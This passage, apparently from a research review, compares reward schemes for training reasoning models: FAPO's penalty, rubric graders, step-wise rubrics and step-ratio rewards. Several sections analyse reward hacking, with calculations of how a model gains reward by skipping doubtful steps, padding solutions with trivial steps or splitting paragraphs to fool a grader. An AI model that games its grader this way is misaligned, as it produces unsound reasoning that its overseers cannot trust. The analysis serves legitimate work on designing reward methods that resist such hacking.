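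Shorter solutions take less compute to generate, and there is no sign that the change harmed Qwen2.5-32B. Harm is a greater concern for models that depend on exploring several approaches in writing. FAPO's rollouts from Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 2,300 tokens, while those from Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model, averaged 12,000. Ding and colleagues timed FAPO on Qwen3-4B but didn't report its accuracy, so we don't know whether discouraging withdrawn errors would lower such a model's accuracy.

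### Does the grader need special training?

To test how much grader quality matters, Ding and colleagues also ran FAPO with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the base model for FAPO-GenRM-4B, as the grader. FAPO-GenRM-4B led to better performance. They conclude that a grader's score on FlawedPositiveBench predicts how well it will work in training, and that even small improvements in detection can yield substantial gains.

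A comparison of two graders can't establish a general relationship, and an F1 gain of about 8 points isn't a small improvement in detection. But the result suggests that false alarms do more damage than missed flaws, at least in this range. The untrained grader catches more flaws, but it flags about 19 percent of sound solutions. In a group of eight sound solutions, it would flag at least one 82 percent of the time, again assuming independent errors.

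That would make sense given how FAPO works. If the grader misses a flaw, the answer earns the same reward as it would under ordinary outcome training, but a false alarm lowers the reward for sound reasoning that outcome training would have rewarded correctly.

The experiments don't include a run that penalizes right answers at random, at the same rate as the grader. Such a run would show whether some of the gain comes from having any signal at all in groups where every answer is right. Random penalties seem more likely to hurt than help, and the worse result with the untrained grader is consistent with that, but the run would be an easy way to rule out this explanation. The experiments also don't include a run in which a discriminative PRM supplies the flags, so they don't show that the grader has to write critiques.

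### How large should the penalty be?

In the abstract, Ding and colleagues call the penalty "parameter-free", because the rule that fully correct rollouts should outnumber wrong ones fixes λ at 1. Their test of other values with the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't support setting λ to 1. The table shows their performance score for each value.

| λ | Reward for a flawed positive | Flawed positives lose when | Score |
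|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward) | 1 | never | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | c > 2w | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 0 | c > w | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | c > w/2 | 39.6 |

The values 2/3 and 4/3 follow from the formula λ = 2/(ρ + 1), where ρ is the ratio c/w at which the advantage changes sign. Ding and colleagues print λ as 1/3 and −1/3 for these two settings, which appear to be the values of 1 − λ. A penalty of −1/3 would give a flawed positive a reward of 4/3, more than a sound solution receives, so the printed figure is almost certainly a mistake.

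Every setting of λ beat the outcome reward, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on a lucky choice. But scores rose as the penalty got harsher, and the best setting beat the default by 2.8 points. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the best performance requires tuning λ. It is the method's one parameter, and its default works reasonably well.

The scores were still rising at the largest λ in the table. Setting λ = 2 would score flawed positives as wrong, as in the preliminary trial, but that trial used a different grader, and Ding and colleagues compared it only with the baseline. So they haven't shown that a moderate penalty ends up better than scoring flawed positives as wrong. A moderate penalty avoids the slow start, which matters if computing time is short. But that isn't enough to show that flawed positives are useful stepping stones, because a model that starts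 slowly might finish ahead.

The other settings also don't test it on the questions where it matters most. When a group contains only two kinds of rollout, normalization cancels the size of λ, so the choice of value matters only when a group contains fully correct, flawed and wrong rollouts. When no rollout is fully correct, all four settings reward flawed positives equally, and only a λ of 2 or higher would remove that reward.

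### What the grading costs

Ding and colleagues report that grading adds less than 20 percent to training time, even though the grader often writes more than the model it grades.

| Model in training | Average solution (tokens) | Average critique (tokens) | Share of training time spent on grading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,100 | 3,000 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,300 | 3,200 | 14 |
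| Qwen3-4B | 12,000 | 3,800 | 10 |

When a model generates a batch of rollouts, many processors sit idle while the longest ones finish. Ding and colleagues used part of this time by sending each rollout to the grader as soon as it finished. The grader ran as a separate service, and a router spread requests over several servers. They also trained the grader to avoid very long critiques.

For the larger model, grading takes 14 percent of the total time, which makes training about 16 percent longer than it would be without grading if everything else stayed the same. For the smaller model, the share is 18 percent and the increase about 22 percent. The reported limit of 20 percent is therefore plausible for the larger model but slightly low for the smaller one, unless some of the grading overlapped with other work. The limit covers only time, and a separate grading service needs its own processors,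 so total computing could increase by more.

Grading takes a smaller share of the time when solutions are long, because the critiques hardly get longer. Ding and colleagues regard this as good news for reasoning models, but it may also mean that the grader checks long solutions less thoroughly. It writes almost three tokens per solution token for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only about a third of a token for Qwen3-4B. The benchmark's solutions are short, so it can't show whether the grader misses more flaws in long ones.

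### Baselines, repeated runs and other tests

Ding and colleagues mention no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the size of chance differences between their models is unknown. Results from other teams suggest that it could be substantial. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the open-source training framework that Ding and colleagues used, lists three runs of outcome training on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

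- With the full DAPO recipe, the model reached 52 percent on the 2024 AIME.
- Without dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, it reached 50 percent.
- Without dynamic sampling or the token-level loss, which gives every token in a batch equal weight, it reached 44 percent.

Ding and colleagues used the token-level loss and don't list dynamic sampling among their techniques, so the 50 percent run is the closest match. Their baseline reached 38.9 percent and their FAPO model 42.4 percent. One likely reason for the shortfall is that they cut the number of rollouts per question from 16 to 8 to save time. Wen and colleagues' repeat of the DAPO training also fell about six points short of the original result. Differences in set-up between teams can make a larger difference than the 3.5 points that FAPO gained.

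The comparison within the FAPO study is still fair, because both models trained with the same settings, but it is unclear whether the gain would hold with a stronger baseline. Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer is right, while FAPO gets some training signal from those that contain flagged solutions. If much of FAPO's advantage comes from that signal, combining the two techniques may yield less than the sum of their separate gains.

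Both base models also date from 2024. Ding and colleagues chose them because models without earlier reinforcement learning start near zero and show the whole course of training. They leave larger models and other architectures to future work. Several newer open models already solve close to 90 percent of AIME problems before any further training. On questions that easy, fully correct rollouts would nearly always outnumber wrong ones, so FAPO would penalize almost every flagged answer. That would include false alarms, which make up a larger share of flags when flaws are rare.

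No other team seems to have published a replication of FAPO. The nearest independent test is *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which trained models on problems that combine text and images and tested them on five benchmarks. It measured reasoning-consistent accuracy, which counts a right answer only if the reasoning supports it. Outcome training raised accuracy but left this measure unchanged, because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent.

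After two passes through the training data, the outcome-trained model had a reasoning-consistent accuracy of 47.4 percent. A generative reward that scored each rollout separately raised it to 52.3 percent, and a reward based on ranking the right answers to the same question against one another raised it to 54.7 percent. The models, data and rewards all differ from FAPO's, so the study can't confirm that Ding and colleagues' particular penalty works. But it supports the broader claim that giving smaller rewards to poorly reasoned right answers can improve reasoning, and it suggests that comparing solutions may work better than judging each one separately.

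## Does grading a whole solution against a rubric work better?

FAPO's grader gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a solution that omits one routine check can lose as much reward as one with a made-up derivation. Mang and colleagues trained a grader, the Rubric Reward Model, that scores each solution from 0 to 10 against criteria specific to the problem. This score replaces the outcome reward in training. They built the grader in three steps.

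The team first sampled 10,000 mathematics problems from a dataset called Polaris, removed those where Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer disagreed with the reference, and had Gemini write a ten-point rubric for each of the roughly 9,000 that remained. Gemini's instructions included a sample rubric for a problem that asks for a proof that four given points form a square. It gives one point for choosing a strategy, six for calculating the properties that strategy needs, and three for linking them to the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn all six points, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. Gemini had to allow for any valid method and avoid vague terms such as "rigor". The rubrics also target the six kinds of flaw the team had found, for instance by deducting points when an answer appears without a derivation.

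Next, Gemini scored candidate solutions against the rubrics. Some solutions came from the team's outcome-trained model and others from Gemini, which supplied more good ones. The team then sampled from the scored solutions so that high, middling and low scores were all well represented.

Finally, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to write an analysis and predict Gemini's score. It first learned by imitating examples, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10. For example, if Gemini gave a solution 4 points and the model predicted 7, the reward was 0.7.

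A rubric can rank two solutions in the opposite order from an outcome reward. Suppose one solution is well reasoned but has an arithmetic error in the last line, while another jumps from a confused calculation to the right answer. An outcome reward gives them 0 and 1, but a rubric might give them 8 and 2 points. The model can then learn from good reasoning in a failed attempt. But the rubric lacks a safeguard that FAPO has at its default setting, which never gives a wrong answer more reward than a right one.

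### Finding flawed solutions

In a test of how well three graders identify flawed positives, the rubric model had an F1 of 0.693, a prompted verifier that answers only yes or no had 0.549, and a PRM had 0.381. Part of the rubric model's lead over the verifier may come from its special training rather than the rubric, since the verifier had none. Ding and colleagues raised a yes-or-no grader's F1 by about 0.08 through training alone.

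The score carries more information than a verdict. Among right answers that the rubric model scored 0, 98.2 percent had flawed reasoning, compared with 17.6 percent of those it scored 10. A top score therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and training can't discourage a flawed solution that already earns the maximum.

Some rubrics may not cover the flaw, or the small model may predict the score badly. Either is more likely to be the main cause than careless scoring by Gemini, because people checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores against the rubrics and considered 1,301 accurate.

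### More sound solutions, but as many flawed ones

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with PPO, once with an outcome reward and once with the rubric score. They compared the two models on Verified Pass@N, the probability that at least one of N solutions has the right answer and sound reasoning. This metric is the same idea as Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

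On the 2024 AIME, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7 percent for the outcome-trained model and 62.6 percent for the rubric-trained one, or about 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the answer, was 57.9 percent for the outcome-trained model and 83.9 percent for the rubric-trained one, so the gap between the two measures was 31.2 points for the former and 21.3 for the latter. Of the rubric-trained model's 35.9-point lead on the verified measure, 26 points match its lead on the ordinary measure, and the other 9.9 come from its smaller gap. The rubric-trained model was ahead at every N on all four problem sets, and the trend was similar for an 8-billion-parameter model.

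The absolute values are probably too high, because wrongly accepting just one flawed solution among 1,024 attempts can raise them. In the team's human check, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 flawed solutions, or 3 percent. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem 20 times, each time through flawed reasoning, Gemini would accept at least one of those solutions 46 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. But these mistakes don't explain the rubric-trained model's lead, since eight of the nine favoured the outcome-trained model.

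The same human check shows how often each model's right answers were flawed. Annotators read solutions from both models to the same problems.

| | Outcome-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to people | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to people | 152 | 153 |
| Flagged by Gemini | 185 | 204 |

Rubric training produced 53 more sound solutions, but the number of flawed ones hardly changed. As a share of right answers, flawed solutions fell from 38 to 33 percent. A difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in five if both models had the same underlying rate. The small change in flawed solutions is compatible with the large gain in Verified Pass@1024, because that measure, like CoT-Pass@K, does not count them.

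Mang and colleagues report a larger change in the kinds of flaws. In a larger set of solutions that Gemini classified, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

These counts exclude flawed solutions that got a perfect rubric score from Gemini, because the team says a rubric reward can't address them. This probably favours the rubric-trained model, which learned to earn high scores and so may have had more flawed solutions excluded. In the human-checked sample, which has no such exclusion, Gemini flagged almost the same share of right answers from each model, at 46 and 45 percent.

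Harmless errors rose partly because solutions got longer. In the earlier problem about repeatedly reflecting and shifting a point, the outcome-trained model reversed the process twice instead of six times. The rubric-trained model showed that applying the process twice returns any point to its starting position, which is enough to solve the problem, but then miscalculated a coordinate while checking its work. A yes-or-no grader that looks for any invalid step would flag both solutions, although the rubric-trained model's is clearly better.

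### The same model as teacher and judge

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the trained models, so it might favour solutions written to its own criteria. The human check is reassuring, since Gemini rejected 17 percent of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16 percent of the other model's. The annotators could also label a flaw as "other", so they weren't limited to the six kinds that the rubrics and Gemini's instructions both target.

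The human check can't show why the rubric-trained model improved, though. That model's rewards came from a grader trained on Gemini's judgements of thousands of solutions, whereas the baseline's rewards depended only on whether its answers were right. Any reward based on a much stronger model might have helped. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubric format from Gemini's ability. They suggest having Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, but consider the experiment too expensive for now.

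### Giving each step its own reward

A score for the whole solution still gives every token the same reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this rewards wrong steps and penalizes correct ones. They sampled 1,000 solutions to DAPO-Math problems from Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, and had a language model judge every step. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2 percent of all the steps in the 388 were wrong. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 percent of the steps were correct.

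Their method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), uses rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for about 16,500 problems. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, then compared its right and wrong solutions to find what separated them. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric contains three kinds of criteria:

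- Suggestions are steps a standard solution needs, such as expanding the product correctly.
- Pitfalls are likely mistakes, such as leaving out the 2.
- Bonuses are for especially good ideas, such as finding the answer without solving for x and y.

The model in training writes its solution under numbered step headings. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides which criteria apply and assigns each one to a step. Suggestions and bonuses raise that step's reward, while pitfalls lower it. SRaR then applies GRPO's normalization to each step separately, comparing each step with the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. Each token's advantage is the rollout's outcome advantage plus the normalized rubric reward for its step.

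Suppose all eight rollouts follow the required format and multiply the equations correctly in step 1, but two leave out the 2 in step 2. One of those two still gives 10 as its answer, and the other gives 12.

| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Total for step 1 | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sound solutions | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.96 |
| Leaves out the 2, answers 10 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −1.35 |
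| Leaves out the 2, answers 12 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −4.38 |

SRaR penalizes the mistake even in the rollout with the right answer, but still rewards that rollout's correct first step. It doesn't fully solve the opposite problem, since the correct first step in the rollout with the wrong answer still gets −2.65. Every rollout did that step equally well, so the rubric adds nothing.

*DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, adjusts credit more conservatively. It redistributes a rollout's advantage among the steps but never reverses its sign, so a bad step in a successful rollout can lose its credit but can't be penalized.

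Matching steps by number is also a weakness of SRaR, since step 2 in one solution may serve a different purpose from step 2 in another. *FaithMed* (2026), which applies step-level rubrics to medical reasoning, instead compares steps that have similar contexts and retrieved evidence.

### Results of the step-wise method

Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with outcome rewards and three other methods. GRPO-VPS rewards steps according to the model's own probability of reaching the correct answer. RGR-GRPO and Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) both combine the rubric verdicts into one score for the whole solution. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

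| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| GRPO-VPS | 61.68 | 61.40 |
| RGR-GRPO | 63.24 | 67.73 |
| DAPO, outcome reward | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| RaR | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

SRaR used the same settings as DAPO apart from the reward, so DAPO is the appropriate outcome-reward baseline. RaR beat DAPO by only 1.7 points with the smaller model and 0.75 with the larger one. Assigning the rubric to individual steps, as SRaR does, added another 3.57 and 2.75 points, respectively. With the larger model, most of the 2.75-point gain came from Minerva and OlympiadBench, and SRaR led RaR by less than one point on each AIME benchmark.

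An ablation provides better evidence that the step assignment helps. Xie and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with SRaR and with RaR, using only suggestions, only pitfalls, only bonuses, or all three. Each pair of runs used the same criteria, judge and data, and SRaR scored 2.9 to 4.3 points higher in every pair. However, SRaR's average fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points with either of two other judges, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. In programming, SRaR beat DAPO on three of four benchmarks, but by less than 2 points.

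Without the normalization, average accuracy fell to 56.76 percent, and the model put its entire solution under the heading for step 1. The model still received a reward for meeting criteria that every rollout met, and it could get all of that reward with a single long step.

Xie and colleagues also claim that keeping the outcome and rubric terms separate stops a rollout from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the rubric term is on the same scale as the outcome term and can outweigh it. Combining the two before assigning the reward to steps lowered average accuracy by only about half a point.

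They think RaR encourages endless self-correction because the rubric rewards visible effort. On the 2025 AIME, they classed 48.1 percent of RaR's solutions as looping, compared with 26.5 percent of SRaR's. But the rate was 56.8 percent before training, so RaR didn't increase looping overall. The looping did change form, with self-correction phrases rising from an average of 0.9 per solution to 25.4 under RaR and 14.8 under SRaR. The comparison doesn't include a DAPO model, so we can't tell whether the rubric caused this change or outcome training would have done the same.

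The team tested the reasoning with the Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of all solutions that have a right answer and no wrong steps. On the 2025 AIME, the rate was 34.5 percent for RaR and 46.7 percent for SRaR. They emphasize that every SRaR solution with a right answer had no wrong steps.

That result comes from one solution per problem. SRaR reached the right answer 14 times, never through a flawed solution, while RaR reached it 12 times, twice through a flawed solution. If both models had the same rate of flaws, both flawed solutions would have come from RaR about one time in five. A model whose right answers come from flawed solutions 15 percent of the time would still produce 14 sound ones in a row about 10 percent of the time. The test also doesn't include an outcome-trained model.

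### Rubrics and yes-or-no penalties

The results don't show whether a rubric works better than FAPO's penalty. All the studies use the 2024 AIME, but no two use the same base model, training recipe and measure of sound reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a different algorithm, and Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3 models that had already had further training.

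With its 32-billion-parameter model, SRaR beat an outcome reward by 2.9 points on the 2024 AIME and 4.0 on the 2025 AIME. FAPO's gains were 3.5 and 4.0 points. The similar gains are weak evidence that the two methods work equally well, because SRaR's baseline scored 61 percent on the 2024 problems and FAPO's scored 39 percent.

Developers can apply FAPO's grader to new problems immediately, whereas both rubric methods first need a strong model to write criteria for each problem. Mang and colleagues had to discard problems that Gemini couldn't solve, which may have excluded some of the hardest questions, where flawed positives are most common.

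A direct test could train the same base model twice on the same problems, using the same trained rubric model to grade solutions. In one run, the reward would be the rubric model's full score. In the other, right answers that score below a chosen cutoff would receive FAPO's fixed penalty. Comparing the results would show whether the extra detail in the score helps.

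## Why does paying for the share of correct steps lead to reward hacking?

A rubric gives partial credit, but a strong model has to write one for every problem. Counting steps takes less work. The step-ratio reward is the share of a solution's steps that come before the first error the grader detects. A ten-step solution whose first detected error is in the seventh step earns 6/10, and one with no detected error earns 1. FAPO's grader already outputs the number of steps before the error, because it counts steps from 0 and so labels the seventh step 6.

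The step-ratio reward is attractive because it lets the model learn from failed attempts. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard question end in wrong answers. An outcome reward scores them equally, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If each rollout has ten steps, and four go wrong at the third step and four at the ninth, the step-ratio rewards are 0.2 and 0.8 and the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then favours the attempts that got further. The reward also separates sound solutions from flawed positives. But each rollout gets only one number, so training on the better attempts reinforces the mistaken ninth step along with the eight correct ones.

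### Early gains, then a stall

Ding and colleagues tried a step-ratio reward as an alternative to their fixed penalty. The model made some early gains over the outcome-reward baseline, but then its progress stalled. They attribute the stall to reward hacking. They report that the model tended to write only the steps it was very confident in and skip the uncertain ones, which left obvious jumps in its reasoning.

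The published evidence is one performance curve and that description. Ding and colleagues don't report how many steps the model skipped, whether its solutions got shorter, or how often a reader found a gap. None of the flawed solutions they print comes from this run.

They also don't say whether they combined the ratio with the outcome reward or, if so, how. *Reward Loop*, Ding's guide to the reward software in verl, describes how to use a generative grader together with a rule that checks answers, but doesn't include a step-ratio reward. Users write their own function to turn a critique into a score, so another team could repeat the experiment with little new code.

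The missing formula matters because the stall could have other causes. If the ratio replaced the outcome reward, a wrong answer could receive a higher reward than a right one. An eight-step solution with an error only in the last step would receive 7/8, while one that reached the right answer despite an error in the fifth step would receive 4/8. The model would have less incentive to reach the right answer, and its test scores could level off without any skipping.

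False alarms could also slow training. If the grader wrongly marks the first step of a sound solution as an error, the step-ratio reward is 0, whereas FAPO's default penalty is the same wherever the false alarm occurs. Counting gaps in solutions at several stages of training, in both the step-ratio run and the baseline, would show how much of the stall is due to skipped steps.

### When leaving out a step pays

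Even without those counts, a simple calculation shows why a step-ratio reward can encourage skipping. Suppose a model solves a problem in eight steps and gets the fifth wrong 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that the final answer is right even if that step is wrong or missing, perhaps because the model can produce the answer without a derivation. Skipping the step would then leave any outcome reward unchanged.

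If the model writes the step and the grader catches every error, the solution earns 1 when the step is right and 4/8 when it is wrong:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4/8 = 0.80

If the model leaves the step out, seven steps remain. Let q be the chance that the grader flags the gap. It would flag the step just after the gap, which is now the fifth of seven, so the solution would earn 4/7. The average reward is

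(1 − q) × 1 + q × 4/7 = 1 − (3/7)q

Leaving out the doubtful step gives a higher average reward than the 0.80 for keeping it when q, the chance that the grader flags the gap, is below 0.47. If the grader flags one gap in five, the average reward for leaving out the step is 0.91. The step-ratio reward therefore gives the model a reason to hide a doubtful step. An outcome reward does not, because it would be the same for both versions.

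The model can learn to leave out doubtful steps without planning to or recognizing which steps are doubtful. Suppose eight rollouts all reach the right answer. Five include the fifth step, two of them incorrectly, and three leave it out without the grader noticing. The two rollouts with errors earn 0.5 and the other six earn 1. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two an advantage of −1.73. The average advantage is −0.35 for rollouts that include the step and +0.58 for those that omit it, so training makes the model less likely to write the step.

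The position of the doubtful step also matters. In an eight-step solution with the same 40 percent risk of an error, the step-ratio rewards are as follows.

| Doubtful step | Average reward if written | Average reward if left out | Skipping pays when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.65 | 1 − (6/7)q | 0.41 |
| 5th | 0.80 | 1 − (3/7)q | 0.47 |
| 7th | 0.90 | 1 − (1/7)q | 0.70 |

The threshold is highest for a late step because a flagged gap near the end lowers the reward only slightly. But an error there also lowers it only slightly, so the model gains less by skipping. With q at 0.2, skipping adds 0.18 to the average reward at the second step and 0.07 at the seventh. In every row, the threshold is at least 0.40, the chance of an error. This holds for solutions of any length, so skipping always raises the average reward if the grader is less likely to flag the gap than the model is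 to get the step wrong.

These figures hold only if the grader catches every written error. FAPO-GenRM-4B caught 91.4 percent of flawed solutions on FlawedPositiveBench. If it caught the same share of errors in the fifth step, writing the step would be slightly less risky and the threshold would fall from 0.47 to 0.43.

An outcome reward discourages skipping a step when skipping makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose developers add the step ratio to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With q at 0.2, leaving out the fifth step raises the step reward by 0.11. That gain disappears if skipping lowers the chance of a right answer by about 6 percentage points, since each point lowers the expected outcome reward by 0.02. The combined reward would encourage skipping mainly when the model can reach the answer without writing the step, including when it recalls the answer.

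### Padding and paragraph breaks

A model can also raise the ratio by adding trivial steps, such as restatements of the question. If it adds eight of them before the error in the fifth step, 12 of 16 steps come before the error. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, although the reasoning hasn't improved. Since that step goes wrong 40 percent of the time, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, about as much as it does from skipping when q is 0.2.

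Changing the layout can have the same effect. FAPO's grader treats each paragraph as a step, and the model being trained chooses the paragraph breaks. Splitting each of the first four steps into three paragraphs also gives 12/16. Merging the mistaken fifth step and the three after it into one paragraph gives 4/5. Doing both gives 12/13, or 0.92, without changing the wording. Dividing solutions into steps by a fixed rule would make this harder, but wouldn't stop the model from adding trivial sentences.

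Ding and colleagues describe skipping but not padding, although the calculation gives no strong reason to expect one over the other. This may be because they deducted reward for overlong rollouts. Padding also adds steps that the grader could wrongly mark as incorrect, and it only reduces the penalty for an error, whereas skipping can avoid the error altogether.

Training with PRM scores has made responses longer in some experiments and shorter in others. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), responses became shorter and had fewer steps. The paper attributes this to the PRM's training labels, because in solutions with wrong answers, the steps after an error rarely lead to the right answer. A PRM trained on such labels can learn to rate later steps lower, which gives short solutions higher scores.

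When *PAPO* tested a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward, responses to harder problems became two to three times as long and drifted off topic. After 1,000 training steps, the trained model's accuracy on OlympiadBench had fallen to 2.4 percent.

Some models exploited PRM scores without really reasoning in steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one PRM led the model to give trivial responses, while another led it to put its whole solution into a single long step. *Stop Summation* (2025) found similar failures. It traces the collapse to one step to an advantage calculation that penalized responses with more steps, and the collapse to no steps to a PRM that scored each step without information about whether anything would follow. When step scores were added up, the model instead wrote more thinking steps and fewer that worked on the solution. Putting everything in one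 step wouldn't work as well under a step-ratio reward with an accurate grader. In the eight-step example, any error would reduce the reward to 0, so the average would be 0.60 instead of 0.80.

*Cliff* (2026) derives a condition under which a wrong rollout can't gain by lengthening its valid opening, but points out that such lengthening is hacking only if the added text is filler or repetition. A model that used to go wrong at the third step and now gets to the ninth through real progress deserves the higher reward. The step ratio depends only on the number of steps, so it can't distinguish real progress from padding.

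### Does FAPO's penalty encourage skipping too?

At FAPO's default λ = 1, a flag lowers the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0. In the same eight-step example, writing the doubtful step earns 0.60 on average, and leaving it out earns 1 − q. Leaving it out earns more when q is below 0.40, compared with 0.47 under the step ratio.

That threshold is the same wherever the doubtful step occurs. It doesn't depend on λ either, because the average loss is 0.4λ for writing the step and qλ for omitting it. A harsher penalty increases both losses, but the loss is still smaller for whichever choice the grader is less likely to flag.

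Skipping therefore raises the reward in fewer cases than under the step ratio, but the incentive can be just as strong when it does. With q at 0.2, skipping raises FAPO's reward from 0.60 to 0.80 and the step ratio from 0.80 to 0.91. In the earlier group of eight right answers, the two rollouts with errors would earn 0 under FAPO instead of 0.5. GRPO's normalization cancels this difference, so the two rewards produce the same advantages.

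FAPO removes the incentive to pad solutions with extra steps. A flagged solution receives the full penalty however many correct steps come before the error, and extra steps only increase the risk of being flagged by mistake. A wrong answer always earns −1, so a model can't get partial credit for a cautious opening.

The remaining risk depends mostly on q. If FAPO-GenRM-4B flagged gaps as often as it flagged flawed solutions on the benchmark, skipping a step would raise the expected reward only if the step would go wrong more than 91 percent of the time. But Ding and colleagues don't report its recall on gaps separately, and their instructions to the grader don't specify whether a missing step counts as an error.

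Gaps in reasoning are probably harder to detect than ordinary errors. If a model omits a calculation but correctly states its result, every remaining sentence can be true, so the grader has to check whether the earlier steps justify the result. It receives the reference answer but no worked solution to compare the steps with. A worked solution helped Lu and colleagues' judge, and it might help the grader detect gaps too.

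The instructions could also tell the grader to treat missing steps as errors, as Wen and colleagues' judge did. That should raise q, but it could cause more false alarms, because every written solution leaves something out and only some omissions matter. A grader that marks an error whenever a solution combines two lines of algebra would teach the model to write out routine work at length.

Ding and colleagues claim that FAPO is strongly robust against reward hacking, citing their experiments and theory. Final-answer accuracy did improve in the experiments, but that doesn't rule out skipping, since a model can skip doubtful steps and still get the answer right. The theory explains when flagged solutions get a negative advantage, but not what happens when the grader misses a gap.

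Skipped steps could also partly explain why FAPO's rollouts got shorter during training. The small human check of FAPO's solutions is weak evidence against widespread skipping, because readers looking for unreliable reasoning found no more flawed solutions than in the baseline, and they should have noticed at least some of the gaps.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

Developers had concerns about paying for steps before FAPO. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a reasoning model it had trained with reinforcement learning. The report listed PRMs among its failed attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, summarizes DeepSeek's reasons:

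- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", according to DeepSeek, and it requires a system for retraining the reward model.

These objections also apply to a step-ratio reward. If a step has no fixed definition, a model can change its score by moving paragraph breaks. A grader that can't reliably judge what each step needs will miss gaps. Retraining the grader on the model's latest solutions might teach it to recognize new forms of skipping or padding. But someone would have to label those solutions, and the model could then find other weaknesses in the grader.

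For R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples, DeepSeek used only rules that checked the answer and its format. It was concerned that a learned reward model might lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. That concern deserves some weight because DeepSeek trained at a much larger scale than most of the experiments on flawed positives. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up to 660 billion.

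But "inevitably" is a strong word to base on early attempts in one project. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes hacking of a reward model for helpfulness, and warns that this can reduce performance on complex reasoning. That is evidence that learned rewards can fail, but not that every reward based on reasoning steps will. FAPO relies on a model's judgement of steps, and late in training its accuracy was still higher than the baseline's.

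### When a program checks the steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested process rewards without a learned grader. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The dataset's worked solutions include intermediate calculations, so a program could check the model's steps against them. The process reward was the fraction of steps that were correct, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

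This differs from the step-ratio reward in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where a step counts as correct only if its result matches a calculation in the reference, and a correct step still counts after an error.

The team used GRPO with five rollouts per question and the same training settings for every reward. They tested the process reward, an outcome reward of 1 or 0, and three weighted mixtures of the two. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. The other measures come from 45 questions, split equally among easy, medium and hard.

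| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | Average steps beyond the reference | Steps matching the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 56 | 3.0 | 79 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 | 64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 | 84 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
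| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 | 77 |

Accuracy was 10 points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. In one problem, a person needs crepe paper to go around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The outcome-trained model multiplied the sides and answered 300, while the process-trained model calculated the perimeter and correctly answered 70.

In Palandye and colleagues' own table, the process-only model had the lowest share of valid reasoning, at 10 of 45 solutions, and the greatest excess length. This contradicts their further claim that the process reward improved the reasoning, with more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. They describe solutions from this model that repeated steps or strayed before returning to the right calculation. The outcome-trained model was more likely to jump between points and leave out important transitions.

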